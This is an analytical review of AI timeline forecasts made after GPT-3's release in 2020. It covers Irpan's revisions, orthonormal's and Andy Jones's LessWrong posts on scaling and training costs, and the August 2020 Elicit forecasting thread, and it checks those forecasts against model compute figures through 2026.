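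Irpan did have a specific doubt about scaling. Developers had already used most of the text on the public internet, so further progress might depend on models producing good training data for each other. He expected this to work but didn't know how soon.

That summer he left robotics for the AI safety team at Google DeepMind. In a post about the move, Irpan (2024) described his timelines as shorter than the general public's and longer than those of people working on the most advanced language models. People had told him that a 10% chance within five years was crazy, some because it was too high and others because it was too low. He put the chance of AI wrecking everything at around 2%, which he considered high enough to work on. He also wrote that current methods had a low chance of getting all the way to superhuman AI. That is a higher bar than AGI as he defined it, but the remark is consistent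 with his median estimate still being more than 20 years away.

In December, Irpan (2024) discussed OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. He saw this reasoning as another way to use compute. In a study of the board game Hex, a program with a tenth as much training could play equally well by using about 15 times more compute during play. Since playing a game takes far less compute than training the program, this was a very favorable trade, though he expected less favorable ones on messier problems. He was more worried than in his earlier posts about whether people would be able to supervise such models, but he gave no new dates.

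Irpan (2025) listed the six posts he had written in the past year for his blog's tenth anniversary, none of which was a new post on timelines. He had changed his median forecast only once in those ten years, in the summer of 2020 after GPT-3, and did not change it again in response to ChatGPT.

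## Two LessWrong posts of July 2020: no more breakthroughs needed, and money to scale a hundredfold

Shortly before Irpan published his new dates, two LessWrong users took up questions that he answered largely by gut feeling. One asked whether transformative AI still needed any new ideas, and the other asked how much more computing power a company could buy if no new ideas were needed.

### From grammar to planning

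*Developmental Stages of GPTs* appeared on 26 July 2020 under the pseudonym orthonormal. Its writer built machine learning models but didn't work at OpenAI or a similar laboratory. For several years he had been saying that transformative AI might be only one or two conceptual breakthroughs away. GPT-3 made him suspect that no more were needed and that "GPT-6 or GPT-7 might do it".

He based this on the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3. The two models have almost the same design, so he attributed GPT-3's gains to its larger size and the extra training compute. He compared the change to the stages of a child's development. As models of this kind grew, they got grammar right first, then content, so that they stopped writing well-formed nonsense, and then tone, at first roughly matching a genre and later a recognisable author's voice. They also kept to a topic for longer, first for a phrase,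 then a sentence, then a paragraph. In his poetry examples, GPT-2 could keep up a metre and a theme for a while before it started repeating itself, and GPT-3's best attempts were much better.

People often suggest that models like GPT-3 lack causal inference and planning. Causal inference means working out what would happen if somebody changed something. Knowing that umbrellas go with rain, for example, isn't enough to tell whether banning umbrellas would keep the streets dry. Planning means choosing steps now for the sake of a later result. orthonormal thought both might be later stages of the process that had given GPT-3 a sense of tone and narrative, since nobody had designed those abilities and they had improved with size.

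Gwern's argument that good prediction requires understanding gives the idea some support, since people write a lot about causes and their own plans. But nobody knew how large a model would have to be to learn to handle either.

GPT-3 turned out to have memorised one of the poems orthonormal had offered as evidence, so the poem had to be dropped as an example. Losing one poem matters little, but the mistake shows a weakness in this kind of evidence. Larger models memorise more text, and a recited poem has excellent metre and stays on its subject. Memorisation alone could therefore make models seem more capable as they get larger.

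Memorization can't explain all of the improvement, however. GPT-3's training data is unlikely to have included a Wodehouse version of Harry Potter, and people trying to tell its short news articles from real ones did little better than guessing. The gain in style and coherence was real, even without the poem as evidence.

The argument is weaker when it moves from the stages GPT-3 had reached to the ones it hadn't. Psychologists know the order of children's stages because they have watched many children go through all of them. orthonormal had three models to compare, and he drew up the stages after seeing what the models could do. The comparison doesn't show how many stages are left, whether each one takes one more GPT or five, or whether planning belongs in the sequence. GPT-3's abilities also came in an odd order for a developing mind, since it could imitate famous authors but, with OpenAI's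 prompts, failed a simple test of word meanings.

orthonormal was open about much of this. Even if he was right about the stages, he was very unsure which GPT would be the transformative one, and whether the cost of training would slow progress before then. He thought it plausible that only a few years remained, but he didn't give a median date. His argument still changed what a forecast would have to be about. Nobody can schedule a breakthrough, but anyone can estimate the price of a larger training run.

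### Jones's sums

Andy Jones (2020), in *Are we in an AI overhang?*, made that estimate within two days. Jones, a machine learning researcher in London, used "overhang" to mean a period in which people could already build transformative AI but haven't noticed. When somebody does notice, the result is far more capable than anyone expected. orthonormal had suggested that his own scenario at least made a hardware overhang less likely, presumably because developers who keep scaling up use new hardware as it arrives. Jones feared the world was already in an overhang. He expected GPT-3 to trigger projects a hundred times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months".

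Jones used an existing estimate of $5 million for GPT-3's compute and guessed that staff had cost another $10 million. Google, Amazon and Microsoft each spent about $20 billion a year on research and development and another $20 billion on capital expenditure. Jones called the total very roughly $100 billion, though his figures add up to $120 billion. Next to that total, $1 billion for a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 looked affordable. The driverless car company Waymo was raising $2 billion at a time for a technology he thought was much further from the market.

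Jones then worked out a price for compute. A V100, the NVIDIA processor behind the $5 million estimate, cost about $10,000 and performed 30 trillion operations a second. One petaflop/s takes 33 of them, which together cost $333,000. If they last a year, that comes to $913 per petaflop/s-day, which he rounded to $1,000.

For a lower bound on the cost, he used a $1,000 gaming card, the RTX 2080 Ti, and put its speed at 125 trillion operations a second when using its circuits for neural networks. Eight of those cards provide one petaflop/s for $22 a day, which he rounded to $25. The table applies both of his prices to the 3,640 petaflop/s-days that GPT-3's training took.

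| Model | Petaflop/s-days | Cost at $1,000 each | Cost at $25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3,640 | $3.6 million | $91,000 |
| 100 times GPT-3 | 364,000 | $364 million | $9.1 million |
| 1,000 times GPT-3 | 3.64 million | $3.6 billion | $91 million |

The higher price gives a figure for GPT-3 somewhat below $5 million, which is close enough for a rough estimate. The lower price is hard to believe. If training GPT-3 cost only $91,000, a university department would probably have done it first. Jones suspected the same, and wrote that there must be other bottlenecks or GPT-3 would have happened much sooner. His $25 price also assumes that the cards run at full speed all year, and it leaves out the cost of computers, cables and electricity. A LessWrong commenter that August considered 30% of full speed normal for a well-run cluster, which would raise the price to about $80.

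Jones made a mistake with the largest model, which he sized at one zettaflop/s-day, or a million petaflop/s-days, and priced at $1 billion. That is only about 275 times the compute GPT-3 used. A model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute would cost $3.6 billion at his higher price, and $1 billion only if a petaflop/s-day cost $275. The mistake doesn't ruin his argument, since $3.6 billion was still less than a tenth of what any one of the three companies spent in a year on research and capital, but it does make the project a much bigger decision. His case for a hundredfold increase is safer, because $364 million and $500 million (100 times the original $5 million) are both well under $1 billion.

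### What else might run out

Jones also considered limits other than money, and some of them worried him very little. He calculated that 1,000 times the compute would require about 10 trillion tokens of text, because the amount needed grows with the square root of compute. The world's 130 million books would supply more than that on their own, so he would have been surprised if text ran out. He was right about this. Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Compute-intensive models*, a table from the research group Epoch AI.

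The cost of running the model didn't worry him either. He estimated that a dollar bought 500 pages of GPT-3's writing, so a model 1,000 times larger would cost $2 a page, still cheap next to a human writer. The $2 estimate is probably too high, because the cost of running a model depends on its number of parameters, and under Kaplan and colleagues' recipe some of the extra compute goes into training on more text. With 1,000 times the compute, the model would have about 150 times the parameters, and a page would cost around 30 cents.

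One commenter found the low running costs terrifying, because they mean anyone with the hardware to train a powerful model can also run many copies of it. The compute used to train GPT-3 would be enough for it to write about 900 billion tokens, three times as much text as it was trained on. Another reader found the gap between training and running costs reassuring, since a model this expensive to train can't quickly retrain itself. The commenter replied that it wouldn't have to. Developers can adapt a finished model to a new task for a small fraction of the original cost, or use it to train a smaller, faster one.

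Jones also considered what would happen if many companies trained similar models. Nobody can patent a trained model the way a drug company patents a drug, so competition might push profits towards zero and deter investors. He doubted this would matter while there was so much human work to replace.

He took other limits more seriously:

- **Length of text.** GPT-3 could process 2,048 tokens at once, and with its design the cost of relating tokens to each other grows with the square of the length. A novel of 100,000 tokens is about 50 times longer, so that part of the work would cost about 2,400 times as much. Jones thought there were many plausible solutions, but perhaps not within months.
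- **Connections between chips.** Linking 500 processors is very different from linking 500,000. He didn't know enough about the subject to tell whether this was a serious problem, but he expected any new algorithms for it to take more than a few months to test.
- **Supply of chips.** He estimated that GPT-3 had needed about 1% of what NVIDIA sold to data centres in a quarter. A model a hundred times larger would therefore take the whole quarter's supply, and several companies might want one at once.

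Kaplan and colleagues had also expected their scaling law to break down at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, which would cost only $10 million at Jones's higher price. Jones suspected that the predicted breakdown came from their use of short passages, but it bothered him that hardly anyone else had mentioned it.

Jones thought that several of the obstacles would take longer than months to remove, which is hard to reconcile with his headline prediction. He also noted that the compute used in the largest projects had been doubling about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or 23 months, so his prediction required companies to go considerably faster than a trend that many people already thought was unsustainable.

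Jones thought investment after that would depend on what a model with 1,000 times the compute could do. If it was obviously better than people at a wide range of economic activities, which he thought plausible, investors would pay for still larger models. Another factor of 1,000 might cost $1 trillion. He doubted that existing markets could fund this, but a government might, since the Apollo programme had taken a comparable share of American output. If the model could also design better algorithms and hardware, growth might become faster still. If the model couldn't clearly compete with people, he expected progress to slow to the pace of hardware improvements, leaving the world with "merely HyperGoogle". His calculations covered what companies could afford, but he had to guess which of these outcomes would follow.

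### Whether anyone would pay

Google had invented the transformer and was far richer than OpenAI. One commenter asked what had stopped Google or DeepMind from already training such a model in private.

Gwern answered that they had no such model because they didn't believe in scaling as people at OpenAI did. In his view, the research group Google Brain was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative idea. DeepMind preferred the piece-by-piece approach described in his essay, which he thought would need another decade or two. OpenAI couldn't compete with DeepMind on that approach, so it had made a startup's bet on scaling. Rivals could afford to copy it, Gwern wrote, but they lacked "the courage of their convictions".

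Others weren't sure that belief was the problem. Jones's prediction assumed that executives would see GPT-3 and demand to know why a competitor had something they didn't. One commenter pointed out that carmakers could have had the same thought about electric cars at any time in the previous 15 years, but had been very slow to act on it. Another couldn't see what Google would do with GPT-3, which probably cost much more to run than the software that completed sentences in Gmail, and wondered how many people at Google could approve a $15 million project. One reply suggested using it to summarise web pages for search and advertising, but Google was already using the much smaller BERT in its search engine.

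These explanations lead to different forecasts. If Google held back because its researchers didn't believe in scaling, more results like GPT-3's might change their minds fairly quickly. But if the company had no profitable use for a huge language model, somebody would have to find one before Google scaled up, however impressive the next paper was.

At first, Gwern's pessimism about rivals seemed right. In 2021 he observed that several groups had imitated GPT-3 but nobody had made a much bigger model. He thought GPT-3 had used up one overhang, the hardware that a modest industrial research budget could buy. Going much further would take far more money, and he thought nobody with the power to spend it wanted to.

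Asked again two years after Jones's post, he said that both Google Brain and DeepMind had "moved enormously towards scaling". He mentioned DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM, both large language models, and thought that DeepMind had changed course fairly quickly after GPT-3. This contradicts his earlier claim that competitors were wrong about scaling and too stubborn to admit it before it was too late. By then he thought that the companies' organisation was probably a bigger obstacle than disbelief, because they had trouble turning research into products the public could use.

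### Both posts at once

On 9 August 2020, a LessWrong user called human_generated_text asked in which years the chance of transformative AI would reach 10%, 50% and 90% if both posts were right. That meant supposing that GPT-6 or GPT-7 might be transformative, as orthonormal thought, and that models a hundred times larger were only months away, as Jones thought.

human_generated_text answered 2021, 2022 and 2025. In the 50% scenario, Google offers access to a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3 at the end of 2020. Countries and companies then race to go further, with budgets like the Manhattan Project's. By the end of 2021 one of them has secretly built something the size of a GPT-5, and its researchers use it to find a better design for the next model. In 2022 that model, GPT-6, is transformative.

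Daniel Kokotajlo, who was working on AI forecasting and took part in the LessWrong timelines thread that month, objected to the last date. A 90% chance by 2025 leaves less than 10% for everything that might cause a longer delay. He thought scaling might need 10 more orders of magnitude of compute instead of three, or might also need better designs and training environments. The scaling laws might fail about where Kaplan and colleagues had said they would. Training a model more than 1,000 times larger than GPT-3 might pose major engineering problems. Chip factories might not keep up, or a war might destroy the projects or take their funding. Kokotajlo gave these possibilities a combined chance of at least 50%, and he gave the scaling hypothesis only about 50%.

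human_generated_text replied that the 90% was conditional on both assumptions in the question. This answers some of the objection, because a forecast that assumes a hundredfold increase within months doesn't have to allow for delays to that first increase. But the assumption taken from orthonormal was only that GPT-6 or GPT-7 *might* be enough. Granting that something might work doesn't make it 90% likely to work, so most of Kokotajlo's doubts about scaling still apply.

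Money is also a problem, though nobody in the exchange calculated the cost. human_generated_text took each new GPT to be 100 to 1,000 times larger than the last, which would make GPT-6 at least a million times larger than GPT-3. If training compute also grew a millionfold, GPT-6 would cost $3.6 trillion at Jones's higher price and $91 billion at the lowest price he could imagine. The budgets Jones had added up could pay for GPT-4 and perhaps part of the scaling to GPT-5. So the two posts together don't support a forecast of transformative AI within two years unless chips or algorithms improve enormously in that time. The scenario does include better algorithms, but GPT-5 produces them, so someone would have to pay for GPT-5 first.

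Another user gave 2024, 2030 and 2040, defining transformative AI as a permanent three- to tenfold rise in the growth rate of the world economy. This user was 90% confident that deep learning could achieve this with enough compute and data and the right design. They expected a model with 100 trillion parameters by the end of 2024, and estimated that training one in 2020 would take 100,000 of NVIDIA's newest processors 100 days and cost a few billion dollars. They argued that companies would want evidence of a return at that price, which would slow the growth in spending. Both people started from the same two posts, but their medians are eight years apart, and much of the difference comes from how quickly each expected spending to grow.

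A third participant doubted that impressive demonstrations would lead to reliable technology. Five teams had completed a driverless car race in the desert in 2005, but Waymo didn't start testing on public roads without a safety driver until 2017. Someone answered that people constantly use search engines and machine translation, which are also unreliable. That is a good reason to expect language models to spread. The first participant replied, however, that a "revolution" would have to go beyond uses that tolerate mistakes.

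### How long the hundredfold took

Nine months after Jones's post, a reader pointed out that nobody had publicly trained a model with close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Google had made a model with many times GPT-3's parameters, but it used only a small part of its network for each token, which kept the training compute down. Other successors, such as Jurassic-1, which Epoch AI lists among the models that followed GPT-3, were about GPT-3's size.

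Jones agreed. He now found his post "shrill" and wrote that "reality has substantially undershot my fears", adding that he wasn't unhappy about it. He still saw a substantial chance of a model 10 times larger within 18 months, the longest period he thought "measured in months" could reasonably cover, but he thought a hundredfold increase in that time very unlikely. He hadn't changed his mind about what companies could afford, but he had underestimated how hard it would be to persuade the people who controlled the budgets.

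This second forecast was much better. Google's PaLM, announced in April 2022, had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens, which took about eight times GPT-3's compute. The next table shows some of the larger models that followed. Each multiple is the model's estimated compute divided by GPT-3's $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ operations.

| Model | Developer | Released | Estimated operations in training | Multiple of GPT-3 |
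|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | $2.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 67 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | $5.0 \times 10^{25}$ | 159 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ | 121 |
| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | $4.6 \times 10^{26}$ | about 1,500 |

The hundredfold model therefore arrived in 2023, but the month is uncertain because OpenAI and Google haven't published their compute figures. *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% interval for GPT-4 of 26 to 140 times GPT-3's compute, so GPT-4 may already have reached a hundredfold. Gemini 1.0 Ultra probably did, although Epoch AI had to estimate its compute from benchmark scores and guesses about its hardware. Llama 3.1-405B is the first model in the table with a figure from its own developer. The wait from July 2020 was 32 months if GPT-4 qualifies and 40 if it doesn't, about twice the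 18 months that Jones would have allowed in either case.

OpenAI came close to a hundredfold increase before any of the companies Jones had named, which fits Gwern's view that companies lacked conviction more than money. According to Epoch AI, the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a hundredfold increase takes a little under three years, which is slower than the trend Jones started from.

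Jones's cost estimates held up better than his dates. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the training cost of the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars, with spending growing 2.4-fold a year. If Grok-3 was typical, a model trained with well over 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-3 cost less than the $1 billion he had expected, at somewhere between $40 and $200 per petaflop/s-day. Companies also solved the engineering problem he couldn't assess, since xAI trained Grok-3 on a cluster of 100,000 processors, but they needed years to build models this large.

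OpenAI released an actual GPT-6 on 3 September 2026. The company said that GPT-6 Astra probably marked the onset of AGI, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. It also carries out long tasks in ordinary office software, so GPT-3's successors did turn out to be capable of planning.

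This looks like a striking success for orthonormal, though the number matched partly by luck, because OpenAI chooses its models' names. Parekh (2026), in *AI: AI Loops 101*, cites a *New York Times* estimate that training Astra took nearly $10^{27}$ operations, about 3,000 times GPT-3's compute. That is a small fraction of the millionfold increase that human_generated_text had expected by GPT-6. OpenAI also credits reinforcement learning, whereas GPT-3 had learned only by predicting text. Whether orthonormal was right that no breakthroughs were missing depends on whether that training counts as a new idea or a refinement of old ones. He also predicted an impact the size of the Industrial Revolution, and it is too early to judge that three months after a model's release.

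In 2021, Jones singled out his mistake of treating his own "massive update" in response to GPT-3 as roughly typical, when it was an extreme case. He was the only person he knew who had dropped everything after GPT-3 to move into AI safety, even though many people around him should have been ready to react the same way. He had based his prediction of what executives would do partly on how he felt himself. The other forecasts from that summer may also overrepresent strong reactions, because the people most shaken by GPT-3 had the most reason to write about it.

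## The LessWrong forecasting thread of August 2020

In August 2020 the organisers of a LessWrong thread invited users to post graphs of when they expected human-level AGI, and offered Irpan's forecast as an example. Fourteen people did so. Their graphs are a good record of what this small group expected three months after GPT-3, but show very little about what the group had expected before.

### Fourteen curves and their average

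Participants used Elicit, a web tool made by the research organisation Ought. They divided the years from 2021 to 2100 into intervals and gave each a probability, which Elicit plotted as a curve. They assigned any remaining probability to "after 2100", which included never. People could overlay their curves to see where they disagreed. The organisers hoped this would produce better forecasts than exchanging single dates.

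The thread's organisers didn't define human-level AGI. Their review, *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, reports that this worked surprisingly well because people chose their own definitions and explained them. One reader had objected that it would be more useful to predict when the world economy would grow by 30% a year. Somebody replied that a strict question might stop people from answering. That is a fair reason to leave the term open in a discussion, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to average answers that use different definitions.

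The organisers averaged the individual AGI forecasts, weighting each by the votes its comment had received, and said they were sharing the result mostly out of curiosity. The combined forecast had a median of June 2047 and a most likely date of November 2033. It gave AGI about a 30% chance of arriving by 2036 and put about a fifth of the probability after 2100. The medians of the individual forecasts ranged from June 2030 to some time after 2100. LessWrong readers probably voted partly on whether they already agreed with a comment, so the average may lean towards views that were popular on the site.

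The most likely date is more than 13 years before the median because the combined forecast has a peak in the early 2030s and a long, low tail. Participants who thought existing methods might be enough for AGI concentrated that possibility in about a decade. They spread the possibility that AGI would need new ideas over the rest of the century.

The organisers sorted the assumptions behind the curves and found that participants usually placed AGI from current methods between 2023 and 2033, and AGI from a change of approach between 2035 and 2060. A participant's median therefore depended heavily on how likely they thought current methods were to suffice, which was also the question in dispute over GPT-3. Few thought this probable. One participant gave it 5%, and Ben Pace gave it 10% and then 20%. Even Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast was among the earliest, gave it only 30%.

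### Ethan Perez's three stages

The machine learning researcher Ethan Perez estimated a 25% chance that current methods would produce AGI, and explained his estimate. He took his definition of AGI from a question on the forecasting website Metaculus, which roughly required a single model that could see, talk, act and reason. He called AGI built by scaling and combining existing techniques "prosaic AGI", and he thought it would take three steps.

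| Step | Chance that it works | Time needed | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A language model with human-level ability | 3/4 | 1.5 to 4.5 years | 2.5 years |
| The same model with vision | 2/3 | 2 to 6 more years | 4 years |
| The same model acting in the world, for example trading stocks or using web pages | 1/2 | 0 to 6 more years | 2 years |

Multiplying the chances gives the probability of prosaic AGI:

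$$\frac{3}{4} \times \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{4}$$

Adding up the times gives a window from 2024 to 2037, with a median of 2029. For the language model, Perez assumed that GPT-3 would be made 1,000 times larger, and that designs that use only part of a network at a time would add the equivalent of another factor of 100. He expected vision to take longest because developers would probably have to train the language and vision parts together, which is slow and expensive. For acting, he thought the most promising route was giving the finished model instructions or a few examples, as people did with GPT-3.

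The three fractions were rough guesses, and raising each by ten percentage points would raise the product from 25% to 39%. But the calculation lets readers see easily what they would have to dispute. Someone convinced that GPT-3 had settled the first step could set its chance to 1 and would still get only 33%.

Perez put the other 75% on AGI that needed several fundamental breakthroughs. He couldn't predict those, so he spread the probability evenly over the century. At first he left 5% for after 2100. The researcher Adam Gleave commented on the forecast, and Perez then raised this to 15%, to allow for missing insights, too little compute and things he hadn't thought of. That leaves 60% to spread over the 79 years from the start of 2021 to the start of 2100, or about 0.76% a year. Prosaic AGI contributes its whole 25% by 2037, so the even spread has to supply another 25% to reach the median:

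$$2021 + \frac{0.25}{0.60/79} \approx 2054$$

Perez's saved curve had a median of 2046 because Elicit had smoothed his intervals into a curve that declined towards 2100, when he had meant it to be flat. The smoothing moved probability from the later decades to the earlier ones and made his median eight years earlier, a larger change than Irpan's whole revision that summer, which was five years. Perez discovered this only after the thread, when an Ought researcher recomputed his forecast and got the flat tail he had intended.

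Seeing the flat tail, Perez thought it looked odd, and arbitrary in ending at 2100. He preferred a version in which the researcher had replaced it with another participant's outside view, a forecast from historical patterns alone. That participant, who posted as datscilly, had started from a rule that things have an even chance of lasting twice as long as they already have. Counting from the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI research got its name, the field was 64 years old, and the rule gives

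$$P(\text{AGI within } t \text{ years}) = \frac{t}{64+t}$$

datscilly started from a forecast that gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving within 21 years, 50% within 64 and 75% within 192. datscilly then moved the forecast somewhat earlier to allow for the possibility that current methods would scale to AGI.

Replacing the flat curve with datscilly's moved Perez's median to 2040. The rule alone would have given nearly the same median, because it also puts much more probability on the next few decades than an even spread does. Perez's medians of 2054, 2046 and 2040 all reflected the same beliefs about scaling and differed only in how Perez filled in the part of the forecast unrelated to GPT-3.

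He thought 2040 represented his beliefs better but suspected some double counting, because an outside view covers AGI by every route, including the prosaic one, and he had already given that route a separate 25%. His suspicion was probably right, because the combined forecast reaches nearly 50% by the end of 2037, while the even spread reaches only about 38%.

The outside view also had problems. One participant suggested measuring the field's age in researcher-years, most of which fell in the previous decade, and this makes AGI look much closer. The starting date matters as much. Counting from 2012, when the current burst of neural-network research began, moves the rule's median from 2084 to 2028. Another participant pointed out that the rule always makes the immediate future the most likely time for AGI, although people had good reasons to think it wouldn't arrive in the next three months.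 He started from datscilly's forecast and moved some probability from the first five years to later ones.

### Whether planning would come with size

Kokotajlo reasoned much as Perez did, but he expected any success to come sooner. If five more orders of magnitude of compute could produce transformative AI, he thought it would probably arrive within about five years. His median was late 2034. He gave a 39% chance before 2030, while Sammy Martin, another participant, gave 5%.

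Martin counted only a system that could pursue goals and carry out plans. GPT-3 had impressed him, and he could imagine a successor matching people at answering written prompts within a few years, but he doubted that it would also learn to plan. He relied on AI researcher Stuart Russell's list of abilities that AI still lacked: understanding language as people do, building knowledge on earlier knowledge, discovering new kinds of action, and managing its own mental activity. He saw larger language models making progress on the first and perhaps a little on the second, but none on the other two, which he thought long-term planning required.

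He also extrapolated from past progress. By his account, researchers had efficient search by the 1980s and basic perception by 2015, and would have language by 2025. He thought it would be strange for them to pass all the remaining milestones in one decade after taking six to get that far. If progress had become twice as fast, he expected another three decades, so he put a lot of probability around 2050.

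Kokotajlo objected that other trends led to a different forecast. If spending on compute and the gains from scaling both continued, he argued, a GPT-5 a thousand times larger than GPT-3 would appear in three years and match people at almost every task involving text, without any sudden jump. Martin replied that for AGI to arrive within five years, the scaling trend had to continue and planning had to emerge from predicting text, both of which were necessary, and he had seen no argument for the second. If a model wrote as well as a person but couldn't plan, he would call it "transformative" rather than AGI.

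Their disagreement was therefore partly about the word and partly about whether planning was a separate invention, as Martin thought, or a later stage of the same process, as orthonormal had suggested in July. GPT-3's benchmark scores couldn't settle the second question, since none of the tests required the model to pursue a goal over many steps.

Someone proposed a bet at the average of their two probabilities, 22%. Martin would pay Kokotajlo $78 if AGI arrived before 2030, and Kokotajlo would pay Martin $22 if it didn't. By their own estimates each would gain $17 on average:

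$$0.39 \times 78 - 0.61 \times 22 = 0.95 \times 22 - 0.05 \times 78 = 17$$

Martin said he would take it, since if he lost he would be too excited, terrified or dead to care. Kokotajlo thought that if he won, he might not be alive to collect, or might have little use for money. He therefore saw the offer as a 61% chance of paying $22 and a 39% chance of gaining nothing. In an earlier bet at 10 to 1, a third person had lent him his possible winnings in advance, to be repaid in 2030. Without such a loan, someone who expects AGI soon can reasonably refuse a bet whose odds look favourable, so a refusal is poor evidence that they don't believe their own forecast.

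Ben Pace objected to Kokotajlo that even if scaling was the right path, it might require projects on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider, which people organise slowly. Kokotajlo thought this mattered only in a narrow range of cases. He thought existing money and hardware would be enough if AGI took fewer than five more orders of magnitude of compute, and that nobody would get there without new ideas if it took more than seven. The outcome would therefore depend on a giant project only if AGI took between five and seven.

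### The hardware objection

The most pessimistic argument came from Tim Dettmers, who thought AGI was physically impossible on ordinary computers. Dettmers, a doctoral student at the University of Washington and a visiting researcher at Facebook, worked on very large language models and on running them across many chips.

Dettmers based his forecast on the physical limits of computer hardware. Engineers can't build structures smaller than atoms, and a chip can shed only so much heat from each square centimetre. Fast memory gets slower as it gets larger. Adding more chips helps only up to a point because they have to exchange data, and doubling their number sometimes doubled the training time. Dettmers expected the industry to reach these limits within a couple of years. He thought two more orders of magnitude of capability were realistic, with another one or two from networks designed to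 spread better across chips. After that, he saw hope only in quantum computers. His forecast for AGI peaked between 2035 and 2037 if they worked out, but otherwise he thought AGI would never come.

When someone asked whether the brain used quantum computing, Dettmers thought it didn't, at least not in a way that mattered for its computing power. The brain runs on about 20 watts, which shows that matter can be arranged to compute that efficiently, but he saw no way to build anything as dense in silicon without it overheating, or to understand the brain well enough to grow one.

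Another participant thought people were hugely underestimating the room to scale. A signal takes about five milliseconds to pass from one neuron to the next. Light travels 1,500 kilometres in that time, so a computer the size of the Moon could still keep up with a brain. The example shows that the speed of light isn't the obstacle, but it doesn't address heat or cost. The same participant agreed that moving data between chips was a serious but fixable problem with 2020 technology.

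*Comments on The Singularity Is Nowhere Near* raises a more basic objection to how Dettmers estimates the brain's computation. Evolution may have done by brute force what a programmer could do with a shortcut. Counting the brain's operations therefore gives an upper bound on the compute that human-level AI needs, but Dettmers would have needed a lower bound to prove that AI can't reach that level.

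Dettmers's forecast also depended on his definition of AGI, which required that a machine not make any "silly" mistakes that a competent person would avoid. If AGI only had to solve problems better than people on average, he said, he would pretty much agree with Perez. So although Dettmers called AGI impossible and Perez gave it an even chance by about 2046, they differed mainly over how reliable a machine had to be.

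Six years later, his prediction about compute looks too low. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train the leading language models has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. If training compute is a fair measure of what he meant by capability, that growth of four orders of magnitude matches the most he had allowed for, even with better designs. Developers also connected far more chips than he thought practical. The largest data centre Epoch AI lists has capacity equivalent to 1.5 million NVIDIA H100 processors.

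Dettmers maintained his argument. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he describes moving his research to programs that write and repair software, which he had come to see as the most promising direction in the field. But in "Why AGI Will Not Happen", an essay published a month earlier, he wrote that graphics processors had stopped improving in performance relative to cost around 2018, apart from one-off tricks such as using less precise numbers. He expected scaling to keep producing gains for one or two more years. His criteria for AGI now also included the ability to do physical work.

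In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Dan Fu, who leads the computing company's work on low-level software for chips, replied that developers were leaving much of their existing hardware idle and could gain another order of magnitude by designing software and hardware together. Epoch AI also finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023, though some of that gain may come from the tricks Dettmers had in mind. Dettmers has a better case on cost. Compute per dollar has grown much more slowly than the compute used in the largest training runs, so developers have had to keep spending more, and they can't do that forever.

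### Forecasts that GPT-3 moved less

One participant thought that "lots of people have updated too much on GPT-3" and that current methods still lacked key insights into general intelligence. But they expected that finding those insights wouldn't take too long, because so many researchers were looking. They could therefore give GPT-3 less weight than others did and still expect AGI fairly soon. They didn't say how much others had updated or how large an update was justified.

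Another forecaster gave a median of January 2079, with a 5% chance by September 2029 and a 25% chance by January 2049. This forecaster dated AGI to the first year of radical economic, technological or scientific progress. The date was late mainly because turning an expensive demonstration into a profitable product takes a lot of work. The essential tasks that were hardest to automate would also hold back progress. A better language model therefore changes the forecast only a little, because the slow work comes after the model exists.

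The gap between 2079 and Kokotajlo's 2034 thus reflects disagreement about both AI and the economy. A commenter on the organisers' review thought the numbers meant little for this reason. The definitions of AGI the commenter could imagine ranged from a collection of systems that replaced most menial jobs and worked more than half the time to a system that matched everyone at everything, with no training and at no cost.

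### What a single forecast leaves out

The median of 2047 does not measure GPT-3's effect on LessWrong, because most participants posted only one forecast, and measuring a revision requires two forecasts of the same event by the same person. Some participants may have expected AGI in the 2040s for years. People also chose whether to take part, so a few enthusiasts could have pulled the average earlier without anyone changing their mind.

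Rohin Shah's median forecast for transformative AI moved later between 2019 and the summer of 2020, even though in June 2020 he had called GPT-3 a powerful demonstration that networks can learn to reason generally. His forecast in the thread came from a quantitative model with a slight adjustment. Some time later he wrote that he had moved towards shorter timelines, to a median of roughly 2045, so his 2020 median must have been later than that. He then discovered that his 2019 median had been around 2040.

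Shah said the change came when he read Ajeya Cotra's report, which estimates how much compute transformative AI would need. GPT-3 may still have moved his forecast earlier, with the report moving it later by a larger amount. Nobody could have separated the two effects using only the curve he posted, or even told whether his forecast had moved earlier or later overall. His surprise at the 2019 figure also suggests that people don't reliably remember their old forecasts, so asking participants afterwards wouldn't have solved the problem.

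A few comments mention the commenter's earlier views. One non-expert thought two inventions might be enough for AGI, a working memory and a way for the model to keep running after it had answered, and said they would have laughed at such a forecast five months earlier. Another commenter remembered being laughed at for calling GPT-2 a very big advance towards AGI, so GPT-3 can't have been what first convinced them. Neither gave a number for their earlier forecast.

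The organisers identified two people, Perez and Pace, who revised their forecasts in the thread. Pace had put 30% on humanity agreeing to hold off building AGI until it was safe. After a reader called this wildly optimistic, Pace lowered his forecast to 15%, which now covered both any such stable state and a civilisational collapse. Both he and Perez were responding to other people's comments, so the thread is better evidence of how a week's discussion changed forecasts than of how GPT-3 did.

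### Later changes of mind

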